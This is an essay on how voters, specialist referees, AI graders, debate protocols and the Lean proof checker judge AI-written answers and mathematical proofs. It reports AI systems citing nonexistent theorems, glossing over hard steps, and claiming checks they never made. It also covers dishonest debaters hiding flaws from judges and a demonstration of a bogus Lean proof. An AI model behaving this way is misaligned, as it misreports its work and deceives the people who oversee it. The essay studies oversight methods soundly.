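*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that works like Chatbot Arena but asks researchers to vote on answers about scientific literature. A typical question is what makes large RNA molecules hard to characterize for use in therapies. The site finds 30 relevant passages from papers and gives them to two models, which each write an answer with citations. Software removes bold type, bullet points and other formatting so voters mostly compare content.

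The first voters were 102 researchers, each of whom had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and taken an hour of training. By January 2026 the site had 20,832 votes. When a second researcher from a closely related field judged a sample of the same answers, the two agreed 82% of the time. Researchers who judged an answer pair again after at least two weeks made the same choice 94% of the time. Agreement between two researchers was 0.76 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement. A similar calculation for the crowd and the Berkeley students gives values from about −0.1 to 0.4. The comparison is rough because the questions, voting options and exact formulas differ, but the researchers clearly had much more of a shared standard. Their agreement doesn't prove they were right, since specialists can share a mistake.

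Researchers and the general public respond differently to citations. In Search Arena, where the public votes on answers that models write using web search, citations that supported the text made an answer more popular (a Bradley–Terry coefficient of 0.29), but irrelevant citations helped almost as much (0.27). In SciArena, where researchers vote, supporting citations helped (0.155), and citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the text hurt (−0.154). Researchers also cared less about length, with a coefficient of 0.141, against 0.25 in Chatbot Arena. In an otherwise even match, an answer one unit longer on the length scale would get 54% of the researchers' votes and 56% of the public's.

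The public thus seems to reward answers that appear to have evidence, while researchers seem to check the evidence. Some of the difference may come from the sites, since SciArena removes formatting and its users come to read about research. Its researchers also weren't specialists in every subject. When three SciArena authors reviewed 150 votes from the wider scientific community, they could not judge 17 because they didn't know the subject, and they considered 12 of the other 133 wrong.

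Even researchers' votes do not always favor newer models. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, still led SciArena in January 2026 with 1151 points, ahead of GPT-5 with 1123 and GPT-5.1 with 1080. GPT-5.1's score was uncertain because it had been in only 200 head-to-head comparisons, but o3 may well have been better at this task. Zhao and colleagues found that o3 explained the cited papers in more detail, used more precise terms and covered more ground. A model that had improved mainly at proving theorems would score little higher on questions like these, even with expert voters.

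### Progress over time

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, calculated that the average vote-based rating of models on Arena rose by 245 Elo points between May 2023 and August 2024. A typical model from the end of that period would score about 78% against a typical one from the beginning. The gain may reflect better style as well as better content. Caoui, an economist at the University of Toronto, studied LMArena using methods for estimating consumer demand. He attributes 61% of the average user's welfare gain to improvements in model intelligence, and 71% of the gain for coding.

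Yet visitors were no more satisfied. The share of votes for "both are bad" was 19.4% in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. Chen and colleagues found the reason in 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes from both years to compare directly, and the share rose for all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

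The share also rose by 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts, so a shift to harder questions probably doesn't explain the whole trend. It rose among voters whom the researchers could follow over time, and later newcomers were harsher on their first vote than earlier ones. The records don't include the prompts themselves, so an increase in difficulty that the labels missed could still explain part of the trend. Chen and colleagues think the share rose mainly because people had grown used to better AI, but they can't tell whether voters demanded more of answers or read them more closely.

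In 2024 the stronger model of a pair won about two thirds of the votes that went to either answer, with no upward or downward trend. Voters remained about as good at telling models apart, but they had raised their standard for what was acceptable. In the approval formula, h and f fell while p rose, and the approval rate stayed about the same.

Rising standards could explain why people might not notice progress, regardless of their expertise. Users whose standards rise as chatbots improve may be equally happy with their chatbot every year, even if they could easily pick the newer model's answers in a direct comparison. The same would be true of a specialist whose standards rose just as fast. However, Arena's visitors chose to spend time comparing chatbots, so they may not be typical of people polled about AI.

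Direct comparisons do not always favor the newer model either. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, Karpathy posted pairs of answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 to five humorous prompts and asked his followers on X which they preferred. GPT-4.5 won one of the five, according to TBPN Digest (2025). Blockchain News' *Comparative Analysis of User Preferences Between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5* gives GPT-4.5's share of the vote on the first three as 56%, 43% and 35%.

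This could mean that people can't see subtle improvements, or that GPT-4.5 was no funnier than GPT-4. The poll can't show which, because jokes have no answer key. It is also anecdotal, based on five prompts and votes from one AI researcher's followers. On LMArena, where visitors chose their own prompts, GPT-4.5 was still sixth in autumn 2025 in a ranking that weighted eight occupational fields equally.

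### The critics and the operators' reply

A ranking can also mislead for reasons that don't depend on the voters. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a handful of companies could privately test several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best score. According to The Decoder, Meta tested 27 versions between January and March 2025, Google 10 and Amazon 7. Picking the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are equally good. If 27 identical versions are scored with a standard error of 10 points each, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. That error is about as large as the 21-point gain from a big improvement that only 10% of voters could see.

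In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the operators thanked the critics and said they planned improvements, but rejected some of the criticism as unsupported by evidence. In response to the complaint that large companies' models appear in more battles, they said the site shows the best models more often, whoever made them, because this is better for users. They also defended the ranking's integrity and transparency. They have an interest in doing so, since the site has become a business that reported an annualized run rate of $100 million in June 2026.

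Arena still ranks models mainly by votes, and by late October 2026 its text ranking included GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5. It has kept finding new biases in the votes to correct. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists two from May, when the site began counting votes from side-by-side comparisons it had inserted into ordinary chats. In these comparisons, voters favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to.

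The company has also begun to rely less on users' opinions. Agent Arena, launched in June 2026 for models that carry out longer tasks, uses signs such as whether people download the resulting files, try again or correct the model. In July the company began publishing automatic scores for new models that don't yet have enough votes. Its Alignment Index, which followed in October, covers 90,000 sessions and counts failures such as a model claiming to have made checks it never made. A user who believed that claim would have no reason to vote against the model. But automatic judges have biases too. In September Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than people do, and the best AI judge that Zhao and colleagues tested on SciArena agreed with the researchers' choices only 65% of the time.

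## What specialists find when they grade AI work

A specialist can follow an argument to its end. Few voters do this, and scoring against an answer key does not require it. Mathematicians have graded AI-written proofs this way since early 2025, first on competition problems and later on questions from their own research.

### Right answers and valid proofs

Many mathematics contests ask only for a number, and by early 2025 reasoning models did very well at them. But a correct number can come from a bad argument, so *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 leading reasoning models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Grading the reasoning revealed substantial limitations in the models. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), released a few months later, collects more than 5,000 AI-written proofs with human grades, partly to show how scores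 for final answers relate to scores for valid proofs.

The weakness did not last at this level. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that a general-purpose reasoning model scored 35 of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems in July 2025, enough for a gold medal. That contest also requires full proofs. However, Olympiad graders have a worked solution and a marking scheme, which don't exist for a new research question.

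### Ten questions from unpublished research

In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published *First Proof*, a paper with ten questions from their own research in fields from symplectic geometry to numerical linear algebra. They had a proof of about five pages or less for each question and kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February. Because a question may have several correct proofs or counterexamples, they thought a human expert would have to read every answer. They did not grade the answers themselves and left mathematicians to discuss them online.

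OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions and posted its attempts on 14 February. The company at first believed that the attempt at problem 2, which was about representation theory, was probably correct. Within a week, after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis, it decided that the attempt was wrong. It then gave at least five others a high chance of being correct and said that several more were still under review. OpenAI researcher James Lee mentioned that two of the five came from fields familiar to many of his colleagues. The mistake on problem 2 is too little evidence to conclude that the team judged less well outside its own fields.

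Google DeepMind's Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language, did slightly better. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a majority of assessors accepted its answers to six problems. *RMA* (2026) adds that Aletheia's developers released no solution to the other four, so readers had nothing on those that they could mistake for a proof.

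OpenAI's result is partly the work of its staff. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand steps that experts had questioned, and for some problems chose the best of a few attempts. Choosing the best attempt takes a specialist. Suppose a model has a one-in-three chance of proving a theorem on each of three independent tries. At least one proof will be correct with probability 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, so someone who can recognize a correct proof will end up with one that often. Someone who can't, and picks at random, will get one only 33% of the time. The same model is therefore more useful to the specialist, and will also look more capable.

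### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

In June the organizers ran a stricter test, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). They ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, with no human help after the start. One system was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times, split up the problem and check the work. Thirty mathematicians then met at Harvard for two days to referee the answers. The organizers had replaced the systems' names with code names such as Ocelot and Badger. Two or three referees read each answer, and editors combined their reports into one verdict.

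| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

The first two columns count as passes, so 17 of the 39 answers passed. (ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, and technical faults also spoiled part of Momus's run.)

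Problem 3 is the easiest to explain. Committee members hold votes whose weights add up to 1, and each member independently votes yes with probability p. For which values of p is the total weight of the yes votes at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are?

Values of p between 1/2 and 1 don't work. With two members of weight 1/2 each, both have to vote yes, which happens with probability p², and that is less than p. Values between 1/3 and 1/2 don't work either. With three equal members, at least two have to vote yes, which happens with probability 3p² − 2p³. At p = 0.4 this is only 0.352. Mathematicians suspect that the inequality always holds for p up to 1/3, but the two who set the problem had proved it only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶.

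UCLA's harness and GPT-5.5 Pro each submitted an argument for the whole range up to 1/3. ProofCouncil's answer covered only 1/k for every positive whole number k and 2/k for k of 6 or more. The referees passed ProofCouncil's answer, part of which they considered new, and rejected the other two. Both rejected arguments depended on lemmas credited to papers that do not contain them. The referees built a counterexample to one of UCLA's lemmas and pointed out that one of GPT-5.5 Pro's would settle a form of a conjecture that is still open.

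A non-specialist would probably have ranked these three answers in reverse order. Testing the claims with a spreadsheet would not have helped much, because the inequality may well be true for every p up to 1/3, in which case no choice of weights would give a counterexample. The fault was in the proofs, and a reader had to know what mathematicians have proved so far to suspect the crucial lemma.

### Typical errors

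The referees repeatedly found that the AI systems worked out routine steps in great detail and then hurried over the hardest one, often saying that it followed from standard arguments or citing a paper that did not contain the result. In one answer, the system even explained that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. Such answers will mislead readers who take detail as a sign of care, because the detail is in the steps where errors were unlikely.

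Some faults took less expertise to spot than others. GPT-5.5 Pro tried to prove a statement about maps between four-dimensional boxes by quoting a theorem that was essentially the same statement. It cited the theorem as Proposition 9.1 of a paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. A patient layperson might have noticed this by checking the paper. At least five of the 22 failed answers also contained an admission that they were incomplete, which a reader could spot without any expertise.

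GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to problem 5, about an equation with random noise, was at the other extreme. The question was whether the system can have more than one invariant measure, a probability distribution that doesn't change over time. The proof needed a certain property to hold from every starting state, but the result GPT-5.5 Pro cited guarantees it only from almost every starting state, which allows exceptions with total probability zero. The whole difficulty of the problem was in those exceptions. All three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues remark that a non-expert would have found this error hard to isolate.

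### Old ideas and new ones

A valid proof may be less of an achievement than it appears. Problem 2 was a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that Richard Schwartz had worked on, off and on, for about four years before solving it. Three systems gave correct proofs, all following Schwartz's published argument. ProofCouncil reproduced some parts line by line, down to the letters he used as labels, without citing him. The referees still passed all three proofs because the rules did not allow them to fail correct mathematics for bad citations. Adapting a known proof is much easier than inventing one, and Schwartz had said beforehand that a good graduate student who knew his solution could adapt it fairly quickly.

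Problem 7 was easy in another way. All four systems solved it, and the mathematicians who set it had needed only a few hours. The mathematicians who set Problem 5 had needed four to five weeks, and ProofCouncil solved it with its own method, which proved a stronger intermediate result than theirs. A layperson would find these three successes about equally impressive, but a specialist would consider the solution to Problem 5 by far the best evidence of ability.

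Mathematicians have made similar complaints about credit outside First Proof. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), the critic Fournier-Facio argues that OpenAI now takes part in high-level research and should meet the same academic standards as everyone else. OpenAI responded that it took responsibility for its results and would make small updates.

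### Four months later

For the third batch, in October 2026, the organizers allowed human proofs of up to 12 pages and scored correctness from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could now score lower than a blank, which got zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that this makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the test. An answer passed if the referees' scores averaged 0.5 or more. ProofCouncil passed on nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra on seven, an academic harness called MerLean on four, Anthropic's Siege on three, and Humanize, which runs on the open-weight model Kimi K3, on none.

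Results depend on the harness as well as the model. In First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), ProofCouncil and MerLean both call GPT-6 Astra, among other models, but one passed more problems than Astra alone and the other passed fewer. Siege passed three of the five problems it attempted and submitted nothing for the other five. Blanks like these help users who can't judge a proof, because they can still see that a problem has no answer.

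OpenAI's model had passed five problems in June. If untrained adults had judged the answers as they did in the multiple-choice experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, they would have accepted 82% in June and about 84% in October, hardly noticing the change. They may do even worse with research proofs, which are harder to judge than multiple-choice answers.

The specialists' evidence of improvement is also weak, for a different reason. A rise from five out of ten to seven out of ten could easily be luck, and *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two batches because both the problems and the scoring changed. An 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 50% to 70% would require about 90 problems for each model. In June, 30 referees spent two days on 39 answers, or about a day and a half of one person's time per answer. At that rate, grading 90 answers from each of two models would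 take one person around 280 working days.

Referees can learn more from a proof than whether it passes. According to First Proof (2026), referees found Humanize's answers generally weaker than those of GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Kimi K3 came out in the summer of 2026, which would put it at least half a year behind. Epoch AI had measured a lag of about four months for open-weight models on general benchmarks. The harness may explain part of the difference between these two estimates, but the difference fits the idea that gaps between models look larger on hard questions to people who can judge the answers.

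Citations and writing improved less than the mathematics. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had negative average scores for exposition.

Evidence from physics is harder to weigh. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 suggested a formula for the scattering of gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. An internal model then proved the formula, and the paper's authors verified the proof. A success that a company picks out afterwards shows that a model can sometimes do such work, but not how often it fails. First Proof, by contrast, publishes every answer with its referee reports.

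### Whether anyone had asked or answered the question before

A correct proof can also answer a question nobody meant to ask, or one that somebody has already answered. Both have happened with some of the hundreds of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the model had instead found existing papers with the solutions. Bloom, who keeps the list of open problems, called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it. Bloom had not known of those papers either. A problem can stay on the list because he hasn't come across its solution, so even the leading authority on the list may not know whether an answer is new.

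Google DeepMind later had Aletheia work through 700 Erdős problems listed as open. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that Aletheia solved four on its own, with solutions that experts confirmed as correct and could not find in earlier work. For nine others, it helped find solutions that were already published, some in obscure journals. Without people who could search the literature and recognize an old result in different notation, the count of solved problems could have been 13 instead of four.

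*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that AI solved autonomously and for which nobody could find an earlier solution. The proof was formal, but judging how much it showed about AI required more than checking it. The problem's statement on the website was vague, and it was unclear which reading Erdős had intended. There was also some confusion over whether the AI had relied on a human observation, until the mathematician Terence Tao vouched that it had not. A volunteer with a talent for finding old papers searched for an earlier solution and found none.

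### More manuscripts than readers

OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 put much more strain on this kind of scrutiny. The manuscripts concerned 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that the company had given to an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and special cases of another 27%. Of the results, 42% came with a complete formal proof, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* estimates that about half of the work was unverified at release.

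OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. Errors in such a collection are not independent, so one wrong sign can invalidate several results that look separate. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

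Four days was far too short for people to read all 722 manuscripts, so finding only 17 faulty proofs doesn't show that errors are rare. At the pace of the First Proof referees, reading them all would take about 1,100 working days, or about 640 without the 42% that had formal proofs. Those referees were reading answers of at most 12 pages to questions that someone had already solved, so these manuscripts could take longer. Until specialists have read a known share of the manuscripts, the number of errors found mostly reflects how much they have read.

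Writing the proofs is cheap by comparison. GPT-6 Astra's answers to all ten First Proof problems in October cost $36.

Experts can remain uncertain about an AI's solution even after reading it carefully. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes an open problem that a member of the team had contributed. To get an independent assessment, the team sent the AI's solution to three outside experts, who judged the result new and the argument "likely correct". The experts and the contributor have since verified most of the proof while preparing a follow-up paper.

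### How far referees agree

The First Proof referees seem to have agreed fairly well about research-level work, even though mathematicians in the Loughborough experiment disagreed about half of the short proofs. In the disagreements that Abouzaid and colleagues describe, the referees differed over how good or bad an answer was, not over whether it should pass. One of the two who read ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1 called it essentially flawless, while the other asked for minor revisions. The referees of its answer to problem 8 debated whether to reject it or ask for major revisions. The answer relied on a "fact" that isn't in the literature, and the referees spent a long time trying to prove it themselves. They thought it was probably true, but that the answer hadn't shown it.

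The rules probably helped. Referees had to pass any correct and comprehensible proof, however badly written. They had to treat a gap as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to fill it without anyone checking the repair. The Loughborough mathematicians had no such rule for gaps. The referees could also ask one another for clarification, so their verdicts were not fully independent.

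### AI graders

If AI could grade proofs as well as specialists, the shortage of readers would matter much less. AI came close early on with competition problems. The Open Proof Corpus team trained a small model on its human grades that judged proofs nearly as well as GPT-5, the best grader they tested. But such graders often get help that a reader of new research doesn't have. For example, the instructions reproduced in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) give the grader a correct solution and a marking scheme along with the proof.

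AI graders tend to be generous without strict human standards to correct them. *QEDBench* (2026) compared them with human experts on university-level proofs and found that they consistently gave higher marks, by an average of up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5. An equal excess on every proof would not affect comparisons between models, but if the excess is larger for bad proofs, as happens when a grader misses errors, weak models will look closer to strong ones than they are.

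AI graders can also find fault where there is none. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) describes an AI judge that compared AI-written proofs of Euclid's propositions with those in Thomas Heath's edition. The judge flagged 29 errors, and two experts confirmed 26. The other three came from two propositions about square numbers. The judge had marked the AI's proofs down for leaving out cubes, which Heath's proofs also cover but the propositions don't mention.

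Research papers contain many such traps. One of Aletheia's attempts at a First Proof problem about lattices in Lie groups contains a well-hidden fatal error. It also assumes that the groups are linear, which is false in general but taken for granted by specialists in this context. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) reports that an AI checker without guidance is likely to flag the harmless assumption and miss the fatal error. To test whether their checker could find the error, the researchers had to shorten the text and state the assumption explicitly. *K2-Horizon* (2026) mentions that models also tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since either may involve only a couple of symbols.

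Yet AI reviewers now find errors that people would struggle to find. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes one that checked 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. It found a substantial mistake in every preprint. Human experts confirmed that the mistakes were real, and OpenAI's own models had missed all of them. A mistake in a proof doesn't make the theorem false, and authors can often repair the proof.

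Specialists can check a reported error much faster than they can search a whole paper for one, so a reviewer of this kind saves them time even if some of the errors it reports aren't real. A report of no errors is harder to use, because the reviewer may have missed something and a specialist still has to read the proof to find out.

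## Checks that ask less of the judge

The First Proof referees spent about a day and a half of working time on each answer, and AI systems now write proofs much faster than specialists can read them. It would help if non-specialists could do some of the judging. Specialists can establish the correct answers in advance, two well-informed advisers can argue against each other in front of the judge, or a program can check every step of a proof. Each method still requires expertise, but may require less of it or require it only once.

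### Answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems to have definite answers, often large numbers, that a program can check and a model could almost never guess. The hardest problems, called Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). As with GPQA, readers can see that rise without understanding the problems.

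The reader still has to trust the people who wrote the answer key and kept it secret. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and Epoch did not disclose this at first. A layperson can weigh facts like these without knowing mathematics.

The key can also be wrong. Suppose that a share e of its answers are mistaken and that a model is right on a share p of the questions. If the model's own mistakes rarely coincide with the key's, it will score about

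p(1 − e).

The key then works like a judge that accepts a fraction 1 − e of correct answers and almost no wrong ones. An answer's eloquence doesn't affect its grade, but even a perfect model can't score more than 1 − e.

This became a practical problem with Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions from many fields that the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in 2025. FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for science, used a search agent and human experts to check the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions against the research literature. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025) estimated that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of them. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a few atoms of oganesson,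 each lasting milliseconds, and theory predicts that it would be a solid and react with other elements.

The exam's makers had experts review questions in the disputed subjects. They disagreed with the answer key on about 18% of the questions, and the makers said they would keep revising the exam. A perfect model would have scored 71% on these questions by FutureHouse's estimate, and 82% by the makers'. If a model's true accuracy had risen from 40% to 60%, its score would have risen from 28% to 43% by the first estimate, or from 33% to 49% by the second. Errors of this size don't hide progress in the middle of the range, but they could make models seem to stop improving near the top.

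The makers probably raised the error rate by keeping only questions that leading models had failed, because a model that correctly answers a question with a wrong answer key appears to fail it. If authors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the other 950, the filter leaves 190 good questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to about 21%. Reviewers could have removed the questions with wrong keys, but according to FutureHouse, they did not have to verify an answer fully if this would take more than five minutes.

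FrontierMath also aimed for problems that models would fail, but the score of 97.6% limits how many mistakes the revised key can contain. When answers are this hard to guess, a model can match a wrong one only by making the same mistake or by having seen the key. A very high score is therefore evidence that both the key and the model's answers are correct, but weaker evidence that the model's reasoning is sound.

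### Two advisers on opposite sides

When a question has no answer key, the judge could listen to two advisers who know more than the judge does. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems this way. Two systems defend opposite answers, taking turns to argue and attack each other's arguments. A human judge then picks a winner, and the systems learn to win. The researchers hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose. The debaters would narrow their disagreement to a point the judge can settle, so the judge would not have to follow the whole argument.

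The integral from the beginning shows how this could work. One debater says that the area under n x (1 − x²)ⁿ tends to 0 because the curve tends to 0 at every point. The other replies that the area at n = 1,000 is still 0.4995 and invites the judge to check by adding up thin strips under the curve in a spreadsheet. The judge can do this without learning when a limit may move inside an integral.

Early experiments with debate were encouraging. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debates between people defending two possible answers to questions about short stories. The judges saw only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quoted, not the full stories. They chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they talked to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Guessing would give 50%. *Debating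 with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help, and weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

In both experiments, the judges could read well but hadn't seen the story, so they lacked information but not skill. If a character says on one page that she sold the ship, a debater can quote the line, and the judge then knows what the debater knows. But if a debater shows a reaction mechanism to someone who has never studied chemistry, that person won't see why one of its steps is impossible, and may not understand the other debater's explanation either.

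Later work suggests that this difference matters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included questions in mathematics, programming and logic, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every kind of task, but it clearly beat the judge's unaided answers only when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. When both sides had the same information and the judge was merely less capable, the results were mixed. Rahman and colleagues' *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that people judged claims about Covid-19 and the climate better after a debate than after hearing one adviser. Judging such claims is closer to what chatbot users do, although evidence that a layperson can understand settles many of them.

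Barnes and Christiano described a more basic difficulty in 2020, after experiments in which people debated physics questions. A dishonest debater could build a long argument for a false conclusion, with a mistake that was very hard to find. The honest debater knew there was a mistake but couldn't point to it. A judge can't distinguish this from a case where an honest debater makes the long argument and the opponent attacks it without good reason. In 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a new protocol against such arguments and proved that it works under certain assumptions, but a proof about idealized debaters can't show how well a layperson would judge real ones.

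The errors in the First Proof answers suggest what debate might add. An opponent could have pointed out that Larry Guth's paper doesn't contain the theorem GPT-5.5 Pro cited, and a layperson could have checked. An opponent could also have pointed out that a result holds from almost every starting state rather than every one, but that would have helped only a judge who understood why the exceptions mattered.

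### What Lean's kernel checks

In a formal proof, a program checks the steps instead of a person. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013, is now the most popular language for such proofs among mathematicians. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and more than 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

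A Lean file states a theorem and gives a proof. Lean first expands both into a fully explicit form, in which every symbol refers to a definition and every step names the rule or earlier theorem that justifies it. A comparatively small program, the kernel, then checks this expanded form. To reach Q using an earlier theorem of the form "if P, then Q", the proof must include a proof of P itself, not of something similar. Finally, the kernel checks that the whole proof establishes exactly the stated theorem. It makes no difference who wrote the proof or how they found it. In *Lean*, notes from an MIT lecture, Freer and Subramanian (2026) consider this division between a trusted kernel and untrusted proofs a natural fit for AI.

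Several arguments that fooled readers in earlier experiments would fail this test. The student who wrote n = 3m had assumed only that n² is a multiple of 3, so the kernel would reject that step because it lacks a proof. The argument that the integral tends to 0 would need a theorem for moving the limit inside, and its author could not prove the condition for using such a theorem. A citation to a nonexistent theorem would fail too, because a Lean proof can use a result only if somebody has proved it in Lean or openly assumed it.

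Until recently, formalizing a proof was too much work for most research. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labor in a project led by Hales. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. By November, a mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model could have their own papers formalized, and *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how.

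An open assumption in Lean is called an axiom. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that a false axiom undermines every proof that depends on it, and explains that Lean tracks which axioms each proof uses. Three are standard. Roughly, the first makes two statements equal if they imply each other, the second allows picking an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the third allows treating related objects as the same. A single command lists the axioms behind a theorem, and a reader who sees one beyond these three should check what it assumes. In a discussion among Lean users, Rute (2025) estimated that each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

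The list of axioms a proof uses can expose a bogus proof that Lean's editor marks as checked. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a tiny example that the security company made as a demonstration. It exploited a mismatch between two ways Lean can carry out a calculation. Its list of axioms contained an extra entry, which showed that accepting the proof meant trusting more software than Lean's kernel.

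The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* sets out four checks of increasing strictness.

| Check | What a person does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Double check marks | Looks at the editor | Detects gaps in this proof |
| List of axioms | Runs one command | Detects added assumptions, and gaps in the results the proof uses |
| Second pass through the kernel | Runs a separate program on the stored proof | Detects some bugs and simple tampering |
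| Comparator | Writes the statement in a separate file and submits it with the proof | Detects code that changes what the statement means |

Someone who knows nothing about the theorem's subject can carry out the first three checks. The fourth starts from a correct statement of the theorem. The manual recommends it for any proof that may be misleading, including AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed. A newer version, *Validating a Lean Proof*, adds that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

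### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Suppose someone claims that n² − 5n + 5 is never negative when n is a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). The claim is false. At n = 2 the expression equals 4 − 10 + 5 = −1, and at n = 3 it is −1 again. A natural way to write the claim in Lean is

∀ n : ℕ, n^2 - 5*n + 5 ≥ 0

where ∀ means "for every" and ℕ stands for the natural numbers. Lean will accept a one-line proof of this.

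This happens because subtracting natural numbers in Lean must give a natural number, so by convention 2 − 3 is 0 rather than −1. At n = 2, Lean calculates 4 − 10 = 0 and then 0 + 5 = 5. The proof doesn't need this calculation, because the whole expression is a natural number by definition and every natural number is at least 0. If the author replaces ℕ with ℤ (the integers), subtraction works as usual and no proof exists.

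The error here is in one letter of the statement, so the kernel has made no mistake and the list of axioms would show nothing suspicious. Finding the error takes some knowledge of Lean but no skill at proving theorems. A reader who knows only school algebra would think the line means what its author intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about Lean for mathematicians, gives an example of the opposite error. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. If the Lean version says "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers", the code is still valid, but the statement is false and can't be proved, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

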